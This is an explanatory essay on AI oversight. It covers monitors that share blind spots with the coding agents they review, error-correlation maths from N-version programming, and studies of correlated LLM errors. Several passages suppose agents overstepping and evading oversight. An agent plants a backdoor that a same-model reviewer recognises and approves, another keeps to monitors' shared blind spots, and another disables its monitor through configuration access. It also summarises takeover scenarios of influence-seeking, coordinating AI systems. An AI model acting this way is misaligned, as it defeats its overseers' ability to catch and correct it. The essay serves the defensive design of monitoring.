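# Making AI monitors fail differently from the AI systems they check

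## How a monitor can fail together with the AI it checks

AI monitoring means examining an AI system's actions or internal workings to catch harmful or unauthorised acts. AI coding agents are programs built on large language models that write, edit and run software with little supervision between steps. They now produce more code than people can read, so developers increasingly use AI to check the agents' work. OpenAI, for example, has a frontier reasoning model review about 99.9 per cent of its internal coding-agent traffic, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. A monitor helps only when it notices what the other system gets wrong. If both have the same weakness, they fail on the same case and nobody receives a warning.

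Suppose a company asks a coding agent to build a login service. The service must sign each session token, the piece of data that proves a user has logged in, with a secret key. The agent follows a quick-start template of a kind common in its training data and leaves the default key in place. A second model from the same developer, which learned from much the same templates, reviews the code and approves the key. The tests also pass, since a default key signs tokens as well as any other. Anyone who knows the template can forge a token and log in as any customer.

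The example is invented, but flaws like this one are common. Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app* (2026) describes how the security firm Theori built 28 apps with coding agents, using five models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and then attacked them. Theori confirmed 434 flaws, and close to half of the critical ones were exposed secrets, including default keys. A second look by the same model does not reliably catch what the first one missed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) took 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors, and had the same model review them in fresh sessions. Two such reviews together found 42.7 per cent of the errors. The figure is rough because the study is a small, single-author preprint and its records of the same-model sessions lack the raw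 model output.

In the login example, the coding agent is the monitored system, meaning the AI system being checked. The reviewer is a monitor. A monitor is anything that examines an AI system's actions or internal state and can flag or block them, and it may be a language model, a simple classifier, a rule program or a person. The reviewer's approval of the default key is a miss, meaning a failure to flag a harmful or unauthorised act. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which a monitor flags an acceptable act. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) documents false alarms in code review, where language models reject correct code as failing its requirements. An operator can reduce misses by flagging more acts, but this increases false alarms, and the people who read the flags tire of them and begin to cut back the rules.

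Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several components fail together because of one shared cause. A standard example is two power supplies plugged into the same wall socket. The second supply protects against a fault in the first, but both fail if the socket loses power.

### More copies, or copies that differ

Redundancy means having more copies of a component than the job needs. Some aircraft have three copies of parts of their control systems so that two working copies can outvote a faulty third. This works well against faults that affect each copy separately, such as a worn part, but not against design mistakes, because copies running identical software have the same mistakes. Diversity means using different components for the same job, such as a car's hydraulic and mechanical brakes, so that one flaw is unlikely to affect all of them.

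AI safety researchers have adopted the same idea, which they call defence in depth. Every known AI safety technique fails under some conditions, so they propose combining several. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that the success of this approach depends on how correlated the techniques' failures are.

Because a language model's output varies from one run to the next, running the same model twice provides a little diversity as well as redundancy. In Song's experiment, the overlap between sessions of the same model (errors that both sessions found, as a share of errors that either found) was 52.2 per cent. A second session can therefore find errors that the first missed, but diversity is still needed to catch those that the model overlooks every time.

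In a test by the security company Echo, three models from different developers found mostly different issues in the same code. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Echo had GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) and Claude Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) search the same open-source code with the same tools. After Echo removed duplicates and false positives, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three. Some of this spread may be chance variation between runs, which Song's figure shows to be considerable. Each model also missed many of the issues that the others found.

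Requiring a monitor to be "different" is also too vague. Song separates four ways in which a reviewer can be independent of the system that did the work: it has no access to the conversation that produced the work, it has no memory of earlier rounds of review, it is not in a subordinate role that invites deference, or it is a different model. A reviewer can be independent in any of these ways without the others, and the difference matters only if it removes the cause that would make both systems fail.

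### Four routes to a shared failure

Training is the most obvious thing two models can share. A model that has seen a default key in thousands of templates, and seldom a warning against it, is likely both to write that key into code and to approve it in review. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) concludes that the kinds of bug a model produces depend heavily on its architecture and training. It also reports that different sizes of the same model tend to produce different bugs on the same task, so two models from the same developer will not necessarily make the same mistakes.

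A monitor can miss another AI's errors when the two share training. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites work by Mi and colleagues on a pair of agents that wrote code in Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The second agent was supposed to revise the first agent's work but accepted its errors, which the paper attributes to shared training and a lack of adversarial diversity. Voting does not necessarily help. The same paper cites Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen, who use the term "popularity trap" for cases where models trained on similar data vote on candidate programs and converge on the same plausible wrong answer.

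Over time, the blind spots can also spread into the material that reviewers use as their standard. As agent-written code, tests and documentation build up in a codebase, both the agent and its reviewers come to treat them as normal, and a consistent blind spot ends up in the tests that should have exposed it. To try to prevent this, designers can base the monitor's judgement on different training data, a method that does not rely on learned judgement, or a person's experience.

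Training a monitor differently does not help if it reads the same misleading or incomplete evidence as the AI it checks. The most common flaw in Theori's apps was a missing limit on resources, such as how many requests a user may send. It appeared in nearly every project, even though the models came from two developers. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, explains that a model must know how much traffic the service should expect, and that this number is often not in the code. In those cases, a reviewer that reads only the code also lacks the number, even if its training was entirely different.

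Evidence produced by the monitored system can also mislead a monitor. A coding agent usually hands over its work with an explanation of what it did and why, and human reviewers who read the explanation tend to accept the stated intent. Test results have a similar weakness. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) examined patches that ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for six serious software vulnerabilities, and found that the models often added guard code that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. Monitors from different developers would all approve such a patch if they saw only that the tests passed.

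The remedy here is a different evidence source, an independent record for the monitor to read. A network log can show a connection that the agent's own account leaves out, and an attempt to exploit the patched program can show that the vulnerability is still there. Giving a monitor less information sometimes helps too. Song describes an earlier pilot, also an unreviewed preprint, in which later reviewers in a chain could see earlier reviewers' conclusions and only confirmed them.

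A third kind of shared cause lies outside both models, in the infrastructure and settings around them. Three monitors that depend on the same log, however good they are, will all miss what happens after the log stops recording. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used hazard-analysis methods from older safety-critical industries to look for failures of this kind in a generic AI company that uses coding agents internally. They found that public documents describe four safeguards in some detail (access controls, lists of permitted commands, automated tests for changes to security properties, and sandboxes, which are closed environments for running code) but do not specify who writes the policy for each. If all four enforce the same mistaken policy, they can all let the same act through while working as designed.

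Timing can have the same effect. When a company swaps in a new model, the agent's behaviour changes at once, but the monitor keeps grading it by rules tuned to the old model until somebody updates them. At OpenAI the review arrives about 30 minutes after the fact, and a warning that late may come after the code is merged. An agent with write access to the monitoring configuration can also switch the monitor off. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public descriptions, so they can show where such failures might arise but not how often they do. Replacing the model behind the monitor would prevent none of these failures. The monitor instead needs separate administration, with its own machines, its own permissions, and separate people who own the settings and keep them current.

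Finally, a monitor may detect the flaw and not report it. For example, the coding agent could plant a backdoor in the login service and mark it with an odd variable name, and the reviewer, a copy of the same model, could recognise the mark and approve the code. The copies would not need to agree on this beforehand, since the same model in the same situation may well arrive at the same plan. Such cooperation requires the models to have aims that conflict with their operators' and enough skill to pursue them unseen, which is a much stronger assumption than a shared blind spot needs. A monitor meant to prevent this differs from the agent in aims or capability. It may have no stake in the plan, be too limited to take part in it, or not be an agent at all.

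### When AI both makes the changes and watches for errors

People can observe most technologies' failures without relying on the technology itself. An inspector can see a crack in a bridge, for example, whatever its designer believed. But when some AI systems drive changes in a society and others monitor those changes for mistakes, a flaw shared by both groups can cause an error and also prevent the monitors from detecting it. A month without alarms could then mean either that nothing went wrong or that the monitors missed every error. The society can correct such errors only if at least one check does not share the flaw.

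*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gave one of the first statements of the worry. It describes two kinds of failure. In one, machine learning makes it ever easier to pursue goals that are easy to measure, and the measurements gradually diverge from what people wanted. For example, a police force that optimises for few complaints and a reported sense of security may end up suppressing complaints and hiding its own failures, so the measurements become misleading as the policing itself goes wrong.

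The other failure involves systems that seek influence for themselves. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that wants influence has a strong reason to perform well because doing so gains it more. Christiano calls attempts to suppress such behaviour "immune systems", and argues that they work only while they understand more than the systems they check. Once AI surpasses people, the immune system must consist largely of AI, and it comes under the same pressure towards influence-seeking. Christiano calls the end point a "correlated automation failure". A war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack pushes some automated systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failures enlarge the shock, which causes more systems to fail, and by then people depend on those systems too heavily to recover without them.

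Christiano acknowledges that influence-seeking might be rare, because training changes systems gradually and an early, clumsy influence-seeker might gain nothing by it, but still finds it very plausible that such systems would appear by default. Christiano's later *Another (outer) alignment failure story* extends the scenario to machine-learning systems that design and test new machine-learning systems while automated finance pays for the computing clusters. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* includes both of Christiano's failures in a quantitative model of the race between AI-driven change and oversight. EleutherAI knows of no earlier model of this kind.

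One objection is that the most influential systems would have reason to police each other, because they would have the most to lose from a catastrophe. This assumes that their interests differ, which depends on how alike the systems are. Alignment researchers have debated that question since 2020 under the name "homogeneity".

The reasons to expect AI systems to be alike are mostly economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer can deploy many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. Developers that do compete have good reason to copy a training method known to work, since a failed training run is very expensive. And if early systems help to build their successors, the successors are likely to be aligned to a similar degree.

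Homogeneity among advanced AI systems would have advantages. If one system were well aligned, the others probably would be too, and people with aligned AI would not have to contend with a coalition of misaligned systems. Similar systems should also find it easier to coordinate, which makes conflicts and failed bargains between them less likely. But misaligned systems could coordinate just as easily. They could all wait for the best moment to act, and none would reveal the plan by acting early. Homogeneity therefore makes the outcome depend heavily on whether the first advanced system is aligned.

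Critics of the argument say it is unclear what is supposed to be homogeneous. Companies may use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models (train them further for particular jobs) on very different data, and the models' alignment may depend on that later training. Defenders reply that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly directs it to a task without changing its aims. Critics also note that humans are very similar to one another and still fail to coordinate, and that a deceptive system might be too incompetent to hide, so there could still be a warning. Most of these disputes cannot be settled yet, but researchers can already measure whether two particular systems miss the same cases, which determines how much a second monitor helps.

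### Five ways to make the checks different

Developers can use a monitor from a different model family, meaning one built on another base model or by another developer, because different training might leave different blind spots. They can examine the monitored system's internals as well as its behaviour, for instance with an activation probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal numerical state and so does not rely on the model's own account. They can use a weaker trusted model, one they judge unable to deceive its users strategically, to rule out cooperation with the monitored system. Formal proofs and fixed rules check a system's conduct against a specification, a precise statement of what the system must do, without any learned judgement. In spot audits, a person whose judgement did not come from the same training run closely examines a sample of cases.

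## What a second check is worth when errors are correlated

Decades ago, engineers working on control software for aircraft and nuclear reactors hoped that a second, separately written program would compensate for mistakes in the first, but both programs could make the same mistakes. The engineers worked out how to calculate the benefit of the second program, and experiments then showed that it was much smaller than the simplest calculation predicts.

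### The joint miss rate of two monitors

Suppose two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful acts, and an act gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, the second monitor misses 10 per cent of the acts the first missed. The joint miss rate, the share of harmful acts that every monitor misses, is then 1 per cent.

In practice, an act that fools one monitor is often more likely to fool another. The error correlation, r, measures this tendency. To calculate it, an evaluator runs both monitors on the same harmful acts, records a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch, and computes the Pearson correlation between the two monitors' scores. r is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both monitors miss exactly the same acts. The evaluator must use only harmful acts, because two monitors that agree on thousands of harmless acts may still miss different harmful ones.

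Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give the general rule for two programs: the probability that both fail is the product of their separate failure probabilities plus the covariance of their failures. For two monitors with the same miss rate p, the rule becomes:

joint miss rate = p² + r · p(1 − p)

With a miss rate of 10 per cent, the formula gives these results:

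| Error correlation (r) | Joint miss rate | Share of the first monitor's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

Correlated errors raise the joint miss rate proportionally more for good monitors than for poor ones. If two monitors each miss 1 per cent of harmful acts, both would miss 0.01 per cent if their errors were independent, but a correlation of 0.3 raises that to 0.31 per cent, about 31 times as high. For monitors that each miss 10 per cent, the same correlation makes the joint rate only 3.7 times as high. A developer who multiplies the miss rates of two good monitors can therefore greatly underestimate how often both will miss the same harmful act.

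### Averaging the scores of several monitors

Many monitors give each act a suspicion score instead of a plain yes or no. An operator who has several of them can average the scores, so that random errors in one partly cancel random errors in another. If the errors are correlated, less of this cancelling happens. For n monitors with equally large random errors, where r is now the correlation between the errors of any two, the average is only as steady as the average of this many independent monitors:

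effective number of monitors = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five monitors at r = 0.5 are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent ones. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. At r = 0.5, a hundred monitors are worth slightly less than two independent ones.

The formula covers only the random scatter of an averaged score, not any bias that all the monitors share. If all five learned from the same code templates and give a default key a low score, the average will also be low, and averaging will only make the wrong answer more consistent. The formula also does not give a joint miss rate, which depends on how often all the monitors score the same harmful act below the threshold for a flag. Nor does it apply where any one monitor can block an act, because a single high score is then enough and is not averaged with four low ones.

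### Why separately built monitors miss the same acts

Two monitors can make correlated errors even if the people who build them never speak to each other. Researchers found this with N-version programming, a method that Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s. In this method, several teams write the same program from one specification without communicating, and a computer runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer. Supporters expected separately written programs to fail independently.

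Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this expectation was wrong. Their model gives every input a difficulty, the probability that a program picked at random from all those that teams might have written would fail on it. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* later extended this kind of model beyond software, and it is easy to apply to monitors. The difficulty θ of a harmful act is the probability that a monitor developed for the job would miss it.

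For one particular act, two monitors developed separately both miss it with probability θ². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all the acts. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance, so:

joint miss rate = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every act is equally hard to catch. Otherwise, the joint miss rate is higher than p², the rate for independent monitors, because a miss by the first monitor is evidence that the act is hard to catch, so the second monitor is more likely to miss it too.

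Suppose that 90 per cent of harmful acts are easy to catch, and each monitor misses 2 per cent of them. The other 10 per cent are hard, perhaps because they look like ordinary template code, and each monitor misses 82 per cent of those. Each monitor's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82%, or 10 per cent. Both monitors miss 0.04 per cent of the easy acts and about 67 per cent of the hard ones, so the joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.04% + 0.1 × 67%, or about 6.8 per cent. The monitors' errors therefore have a correlation of 0.64, which comes entirely from the uneven difficulty of the acts.

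Adding more monitors of the same kind reduces the miss rate only slowly. Five of them would jointly miss 3.7 per cent of harmful acts, compared with 0.001 per cent if their misses were independent. A majority vote is even less useful. Three of these monitors voting together miss 91 per cent of the hard acts, more than the 82 per cent that one monitor misses, because a hard act usually fools at least two of them. The overall miss rate falls only from 10 to about 9.3 per cent.

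### Forcing monitors to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same kind of development process, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. In their model, the difficulty of an input depends on the development method, so an input that is hard for programs written by one method may be easy for programs written by another. The joint failure rate of two programs written by different methods is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two methods' difficulties. This covariance can be negative, in which case the programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

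The earlier example can be changed so that the 10 per cent of acts that are hard for the first monitor are all easy for the second, and the reverse. Each monitor still misses 2 per cent of its easy acts and 82 per cent of its hard ones. The two hard groups make up 20 per cent of all harmful acts, and the monitors jointly miss 82% × 2%, or 1.64 per cent, of them. On the remaining 80 per cent, which are easy for both, they jointly miss 2% × 2%, or 0.04 per cent. The joint miss rate is therefore 0.2 × 1.64% + 0.8 × 0.04%, or 0.36 per cent, about a third of the rate for independent monitors.

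If the hard acts partly overlap, the joint miss rate rises by 0.64 percentage points for each 1 per cent of all harmful acts that is hard for both monitors. Chance alone would produce an overlap of 1 per cent, and the joint miss rate would then be exactly 1 per cent, the same as for independent monitors.

These results are the main argument for forced diversity, in which a project requires its teams to use different methods, programming languages or tests instead of hoping that separate teams will differ. Littlewood and colleagues argue that two methods will always differ somewhat in what they find difficult. Even if the difficulties are positively correlated, a pair built by different methods should do better than Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts, provided the individual versions are equally good. Littlewood and Miller also proved that when one working version is enough to prevent failure,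 it is best to spread the available methods as evenly as possible. With five versions and three equally good methods, a 2–2–1 split is better than 3–1–1. The result does not extend to majority voting, where mixing methods can make failure more likely.

A very different monitor can be worth adding even if it is much weaker. In the example with shared hard acts, adding a second monitor of the same kind lowers the joint miss rate to 6.8 per cent. A monitor whose misses are unrelated to the first one's would achieve the same rate even if it missed 68 per cent of harmful acts, because the first monitor misses 10 per cent and 68 per cent of 10 per cent is 6.8 per cent. If the different monitor missed more than that, the developer would do better to add the similar one.

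It is doubtful that designers can produce negative correlation on purpose. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case "rather a contrived one". They add that designers seldom know the strengths and weaknesses of different methods well enough to pair them. *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) reviewed the practices engineers had used or recommended and found that existing knowledge did not support any strong general recommendations.

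### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the best-known test of independence. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program, part of a simple anti-missile system, read simulated radar data, checked fifteen geometrical conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

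The students could consult textbooks but not discuss the project with each other. Each received fifteen sets of inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for each program so that the tests would not filter out mistakes the programs shared. They ran the 27 accepted programs on a million further inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Any discrepancy counted as a failure.

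The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those.

Even if the programs failed independently, two or more would sometimes fail on the same input by chance. Knight and Leveson calculated the probability of this from each program's own failure rate. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software-engineering blog Shape of Code that reworked the data, puts the expected number of such inputs at about 127. The observed number was about ten times as high. Knight and Leveson measured the gap at 100.51 standard deviations, where 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

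Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. Given their failure rates, the two would probably never have failed together if their failures had been independent.

Several programmers made the same reasoning mistakes. For example, four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so the two comparisons give different answers in borderline cases. Another task was to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is 180 degrees when that point is between the other two, and zero otherwise. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

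About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that programmers may make many similar mistakes, or that common mistakes may be more likely to survive debugging and testing. If the second explanation also holds for monitors, fixing the misses that tests reveal would improve each monitor, but a growing proportion of the remaining misses would be ones the monitors share.

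### Objections and a repeat with coding agents

The strongest critics were Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and his former students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). They argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise, not N-version programming as they practised it. The students who wrote the programs worked alone from a short specification and followed no prescribed development standards, and their programs went through only 200 acceptance tests. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. The critics also cited a UCLA project in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. Among the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, there was only one identical pair.

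In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed on only 0.07 per cent of inputs on average, which compared well with the published failure rates from UCLA. The students had tested their own programs, and the 200 tests were only a condition of entry to the experiment. Knight and Leveson deliberately kept the specification short, because a longer one tends to prescribe how to solve the problem. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed exact algorithms for some operations, which left the teams less room to differ.

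They also argued that the UCLA count of identical faults could not show whether the programs failed independently, because programs with quite different faults can still fail on the same inputs. The UCLA project had published no test of independence.

Knight and Leveson's reply is not a neutral account of the dispute, because they chose which of their critics' statements to quote. The best evidence in their favour comes from a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which also found dependent failures. One of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to that research group. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independent failures only for this particular problem. They advised against relying on that assumption for critical systems, but did not claim that N-version programming is useless.

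AI coding agents have since made the experiment easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding agents running 23 models and asked for programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations of model and language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. When these programs were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent.

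Using another developer's agent often made no difference. Among pairs of programs from different agents, there were 158 in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of these the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task required the smallest circle that contains them. If the three points lie nearly in a line, the circle through them is far too large. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents.

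The experiment covers one small problem with a public specification, and the agents wrote only one program per combination. It also concerns mistakes in writing code, so the correlation between two language models acting as monitors must be measured separately.

### Several versions or one good one

A second version of a program may be worth its cost even when the versions' failures are correlated. Hatton argued in 1997 that a majority vote among three programs of ordinary quality could be more reliable than one excellent program that cost as much as all three. In the Knight–Leveson data, the average three-program system failed about one-nineteenth as often as the average single program. Hatton expected this advantage to grow as the programs improved.

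Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) tested that expectation in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*. They removed the worst programs from the Knight–Leveson data one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The advantage of voting fell from 19-fold to 7-fold after four removals, but then mostly rose, reaching 92-fold after fifteen, which broadly supports Hatton. The data from the NASA experiment showed the opposite trend. Voting reduced failures 64-fold in test conditions where a single program failed 0.6 per cent of the time, but only halved them where it failed 0.004 per cent of the time. The three researchers acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but the disagreement is enough to show that Hatton's argument does not hold in general.

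Voting also helped the coding agents' programs in Ron and colleagues' experiment. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. These figures make voting look more powerful than it was. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed, and any group with at least two of them cannot fail, which accounts for 10,296 of the faultless groups. One program with 10,469 failures also accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs can outvote it. Voting did not remove the common mistake, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as most of the faulty programs did by themselves.

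A developer who wants to add a monitor faces the same choice as Hatton's programmers. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of harmful acts and their errors have a correlation of 0.6, both will miss the same act 6.4 per cent of the time. The second monitor is the better purchase only if the same money could not reduce the first monitor's miss rate below 6.4 per cent.

### Kinds of diversity in aircraft and reactors

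Nuclear engineers have tried to make "different" more precise by listing the ways in which two safety systems can differ. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report NUREG/CR-6303 (1994) distinguishes six, and most of them have close counterparts in AI monitoring:

| Kind of diversity | Example in a reactor | Counterpart in AI monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Design | An analogue and a digital system | A fixed rule program and a language model |
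| Equipment | Hardware from different manufacturers | Servers from different suppliers |
| Functional | Control rods and boron injection, which both stop the reaction | Blocking an act and withdrawing the agent's permissions |
| Human | Separate design and maintenance teams | Separate people in charge of each monitor's settings |
| Signal | Pressure and temperature readings | A network log and the agent's transcript |
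| Software | Programs written by different groups | Models from different developers |

A later report for the Commission, NUREG/CR-7007 (2010), groups these differences into overall strategies. Designers can combine different technologies, such as analogue and digital equipment. They can use different approaches within one technology, such as ordinary processors and programmable logic chips. They can also keep the same approach and vary only the architecture, for instance by using two makes of processor.

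Aircraft manufacturers have disagreed about software diversity. Airbus used separately developed software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, although the aircraft's certification did not rely on it. Littlewood and colleagues report that Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have had to restrict communication between its software and system engineers, and that communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Each company did use more than one kind of processor. Boeing's reasoning also applies to AI monitoring, since keeping two monitoring teams apart may reduce the mistakes they share but also prevents each team from noticing the other's mistakes.

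Aircraft carry instruments that estimate speed or altitude by different physical principles. This protects against one cause affecting all the sensors, but Littlewood and colleagues warn that the programs processing the readings may still contain related design mistakes. Giving one monitor a network log and another a transcript has the same limitation if both monitors classify the act in question as normal.

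### When the monitored system chooses the act

These joint miss rates are averages, and a particular pair of monitors can be much better or worse than the average for its type. In the Knight–Leveson data, some three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs. A developer therefore has to test the actual pair, which can take many cases. To be 99 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than one case in 1,000, engineers need about 4,600 test cases without a failure. For one in 10,000, they need about 46,000. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish that separately written programs fail independently at the reliability life-critical systems require.

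Even a very large test is informative only if its cases resemble those the monitors will judge in use. This is a reasonable aim for a reactor, because whether a pipe bursts does not depend on which conditions the safety software handles badly. But an AI agent's own behaviour determines which acts its monitors judge, so if it learns which acts go unflagged, it can confine itself to those. This need not be deliberate, because training that penalises an agent whenever a monitor flags it can also push the agent towards harmful acts that the monitors overlook.

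In the example where the same tenth of harmful acts is hard for both monitors, both miss 6.8 per cent of a typical mix of harmful acts, but an agent that commits only hard ones gets past both 67 per cent of the time. When the monitors' hard acts overlap only by chance, the joint miss rate on a typical mix is 1 per cent, the same as for two independent monitors, but an agent that keeps to the overlap still succeeds 67 per cent of the time. If no act is hard for both monitors, the agent succeeds at most 1.64 per cent of the time, whichever acts it chooses. Against an agent that chooses the acts most likely to get past both monitors, the size of the overlap matters less than whether there is any.

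The same is true of larger sets of monitors. Suppose a developer uses ten, and all ten always miss one type of harmful act, which makes up one in 100,000 of the harmful acts in the test distribution. This blind spot adds only 0.001 percentage points to the average joint miss rate, and a random test of 4,600 harmful acts has about a 95 per cent chance of including no examples of it. An agent that discovers this type of act can use it to get past all ten monitors every time.

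## Monitors from a different model family

A company whose coding agent comes from one developer can have another developer's model review the agent's work. This is the easiest of the five approaches to adopt because it needs no new technology. The argument for it has three premises: developers build their models differently, these differences lead to different errors, and a model with different errors can catch what the first one misses.

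### What a change of developer changes

Developers choose their own training text, model designs and fine-tuning methods, so their models differ. But Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, names three similarities that could lead models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to make similar errors. The models all learn from large parts of the public internet, use the transformer design, and are fine-tuned on human feedback, which may teach them similar habits.

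Models from different developers can also make nearly identical errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares Google's text-unicorn with Palmyra X v3, a model from the company Writer. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although the researchers know of no public statement that links the two. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which probably builds on the other, agreed slightly less often, at 97 per cent. Using Palmyra to check text-unicorn would therefore have added almost nothing.

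The first premise is therefore true of only some pairs. Customers often cannot tell which ones, because developers of proprietary models rarely publish how they built them.

### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim and colleagues tested the second premise on a much larger scale. They used language models' answers from two public leaderboards, both with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as history, law and computer science. The Hugging Face leaderboard supplied 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten possible answers. Stanford University's HELM leaderboard supplied 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with four possible answers. For every pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

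When both models in a pair were wrong on Hugging Face, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time on average, compared with 13 per cent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On HELM, the figures were 60 per cent and 33 per cent. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of the pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance predicts.

Some of these pairs came from the same company. Kim and colleagues used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the separate contribution of each feature, to find out how much that mattered:

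| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 39.8% agreement | 60.2% agreement |
| Same company | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 points | No data |
| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 points | +13.6 points |

On HELM, agreement falls from 62.4 to 60.2 per cent when the two models come from different companies. Chance alone would produce 33.3 per cent, so this drop is less than a tenth of the agreement above chance. On Hugging Face, where the researchers also knew the models' architectures, agreement above chance falls by about a third when both company and architecture differ.

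More accurate models agree more often on their wrong answers, even when they come from different companies. On HELM, accuracy matters about six times as much as the company does, though on Hugging Face it matters slightly less. Accurate models are wrong less often, so a pair of them may still fail together on fewer questions. But when one fails, the other is less likely to disagree with it than one might expect of models from different companies.

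Part of this agreement comes from the questions and not from the models. The chance figures assume that all the wrong answers to a question are equally likely to be chosen, which is seldom true. If one option is the result of adding two numbers that should be subtracted, models from any developer will tend to pick it when they make a mistake. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to the right one, and that some questions are harder than others. The remedy depends on why two monitors fail on the same act. If an act is deceptive enough to fool any language model, using another developer's model will not help.

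A third experiment is closer to a monitor's work because it involves judging documents. Twenty models from five companies rated how well 60 résumés suited 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of these 1,800 combinations themselves. They calculated how far each model's ratings differed from theirs. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies, and coming from the same company added only 0.02, which is within the margin of error. The 0.65 is probably too high as a measure of shared error, because a wrong human rating makes every model appear wrong in the same direction.

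### Adjusting for accuracy with CAPA

Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to measure their similarity, because accurate models agree mainly by being right. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time, with unrelated errors, will both be right on 81 per cent of questions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

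CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For each question, a language model gives every possible answer a probability. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each answer and adding up the products gives the probability that they would choose the same answer. The observed agreement is the average of this figure over all the questions. The chance agreement depends on a₁ and a₂, the average probabilities that the two models give to the right answer. For questions with k possible answers:

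chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (k − 1)

The first term is the probability that two independent models are both right. The second is the probability that both pick the same wrong answer, assuming that each model's wrong answers are all equally likely.

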